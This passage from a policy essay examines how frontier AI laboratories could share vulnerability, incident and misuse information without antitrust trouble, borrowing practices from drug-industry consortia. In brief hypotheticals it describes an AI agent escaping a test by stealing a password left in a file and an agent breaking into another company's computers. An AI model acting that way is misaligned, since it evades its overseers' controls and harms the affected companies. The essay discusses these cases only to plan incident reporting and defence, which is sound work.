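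Vulnerability details are more sensitive, but sending them through a broker could delay the response to an attack under way. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others. Members should therefore send the details directly to named security staff at the affected companies, and those staff should not pass them to sales teams, who could use them to discredit a rival.

Incidents need two separate procedures. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident response, which happens in real time and involves the affected parties, from incident reporting, which is usually one-way, from a company to an authority after the event. If an agent has broken into another company's computers, that company needs to know at once, while the other members can wait a few days for an account shared through an intermediary.

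Suppose an agent at one laboratory escapes a test by stealing a password that an engineer left in a file. The broker's report could describe the theft, the failed alarm and the repair, but omit the model's name, the size of the training run and the product the laboratory was preparing. In a group of six, members may guess which laboratory a report came from, so each report should be harmless even if they guess correctly.

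Safety training results are the hardest to place on one side of the precompetitive boundary. A laboratory that finds a better way to make a model follow instructions has made it safer, and probably more attractive to customers. Publishing the full method could reveal training data and techniques that took years to develop, but if the laboratory reports only that the method worked, nobody can repeat it. Members could share complete results from small or retired models, as drug companies did with some abandoned compounds, and give results from current models to the broker. However, a method tested on an old model may fail on a more capable one.

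The exclusion of capability forecasts will also be controversial, because people who prepare for a danger need to know when it is coming. But rivals could learn what a company is building, and how fast, from a forecast such as "our next model will be able to run a cyberattack alone by March." Averaging the forecasts would not hide much when only a few laboratories lead the field. A company can instead give its forecast to the government in confidence, and outside evaluators can publish trends based on models already released. Once a dangerous capability has appeared in a test, it is no longer a forecast, and the member can report it through the broker without describing the rest of the model.

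Members repairing a shared vulnerability may need to agree on when to publish it, so that nobody reveals the attack while another company's model is still exposed. The clause on release dates should allow that agreement, but it should not allow members to agree to delay a new model until everyone else is ready.

Members also need a rule for handling suspicious customers. Just Security cites a proposal that companies fighting distillation share account details, network addresses and patterns of behaviour. Each company could use that information to decide for itself whether to block an account. If the companies agreed to refuse a particular customer, a court might treat that agreement as a boycott.

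### Seven practices compared

| Practice | Object in AI | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion lists | Files and conversations between laboratories | Ready |
| Notice under the research statute | Standing agreements on joint tests and warnings | Adaptable |
| Lawyers and meeting rules | Working groups and urgent alerts | Ready for meetings, adaptable for alerts |
| Independent project committees | The choice of joint tests and studies | Adaptable |
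| Honest brokers | Incidents and safety training results | Adaptable |
| Computing on private data | Spotting misuse spread across several companies | Adaptable, but unproven |
| Prompt publication | Test methods and general findings | Ready for harmless results, unsuitable for unrepaired vulnerabilities |

The forum's members could adopt an exclusion list like the table above now, without any new law or technology. They would need to add examples that a researcher would recognise, because the instruction "no competitive information" would be as unhelpful to an AI researcher as it is to a toxicologist.

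Filing a notice under the research statute is inexpensive, but it requires a signed agreement and a purpose that the members can describe in public. Joint evaluations and vulnerability analysis would probably fit the statute's definition of research. An agreement to slow development probably would not, because it would restrict members' own research. Holland & Knight considers the statute's protection only partial.

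AI laboratories could adopt the drug industry's meeting rules mostly unchanged, but urgent alerts require a faster process. Lawyers could approve a short form once, with fields for the attack, the affected systems, the severity and the suggested repair. A researcher could fill it in and send it at night without waiting for another review, and lawyers could check a sample of the forms every month. Meserole points out that companies also need guidance on export control law, so the lawyers who approve the form should cover that as well as antitrust.

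An independent committee would matter most for deciding which dangers to test for. If only the largest laboratories choose, they may prefer tests that their own models pass or that small competitors can't afford. The committee could follow the Biomarkers Consortium by including outsiders, such as academics, small developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that many developers already work with voluntarily. It would also need some money from outside the laboratories, because companies can stop an approved project by declining to pay for it.

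The evaluators that Amodei wants inside laboratories could serve as honest brokers. He mentioned METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection if evaluators are supposed to make a laboratory change its behaviour. It matters less for a broker, whose job is to hold information and release an agreed part of it.

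A broker needs excellent security, since an attacker who obtained its files would learn how to break several companies' models. It also needs technical staff to decide what each report must leave out. An evaluator that works inside four laboratories will learn all their plans, and its staff may later take jobs at one of them. The European Lead Factory strictly limited what each person on its neutral team could see. An AI broker could use a separate team for each laboratory, with one small group to write the shared reports.

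Computing jointly on data that each company keeps private could help AI laboratories detect misuse that no single company can see. Suppose three laboratories each investigate a network address once it sends them 1,000 suspicious requests in a day. An attacker who sends 400 to each would escape investigation. With the masking method that the drug companies used for model updates, the laboratories could add their counts and learn only the total of 1,200, which is high enough to prompt an investigation.

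The method has weaknesses in such a small group. A laboratory can subtract its own count from the total and learn what the other two saw together. If only two laboratories take part, each learns the other's exact number. The laboratories would also need to record requests in the same way, and innocent customers can share a network address. A trial on old data would show whether the alarms are accurate enough to be useful.

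Federated learning of a large joint model suits AI laboratories much less well. Drug companies used the model as a tool for finding the products they sold, whereas AI laboratories sell the model itself, so training one together would remove much of the competition between them. The laboratories could more easily justify a small joint model that does one safety task, such as recognising requests for help with a biological weapon.

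Publishing quickly worked for the SNP Consortium because nobody could do much harm with a map of genetic variation. AI laboratories can publish many evaluation methods just as quickly, and their competitors would benefit immediately. But laboratories should not publish an attack that still works. Delaying publication doesn't solve this problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot fix the copies people already have.

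The forum expects to produce some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly. If only members receive them, small laboratories will have weaker defences and their users will face more risk. Instead of publishing these tools, the forum could reasonably give them to any developer on the same day as members, if the developer can keep them secure and signs the same confidentiality terms. The forum's planned trial with non-members would widen access, but it begins with other frontier companies, so start-ups may have to wait.
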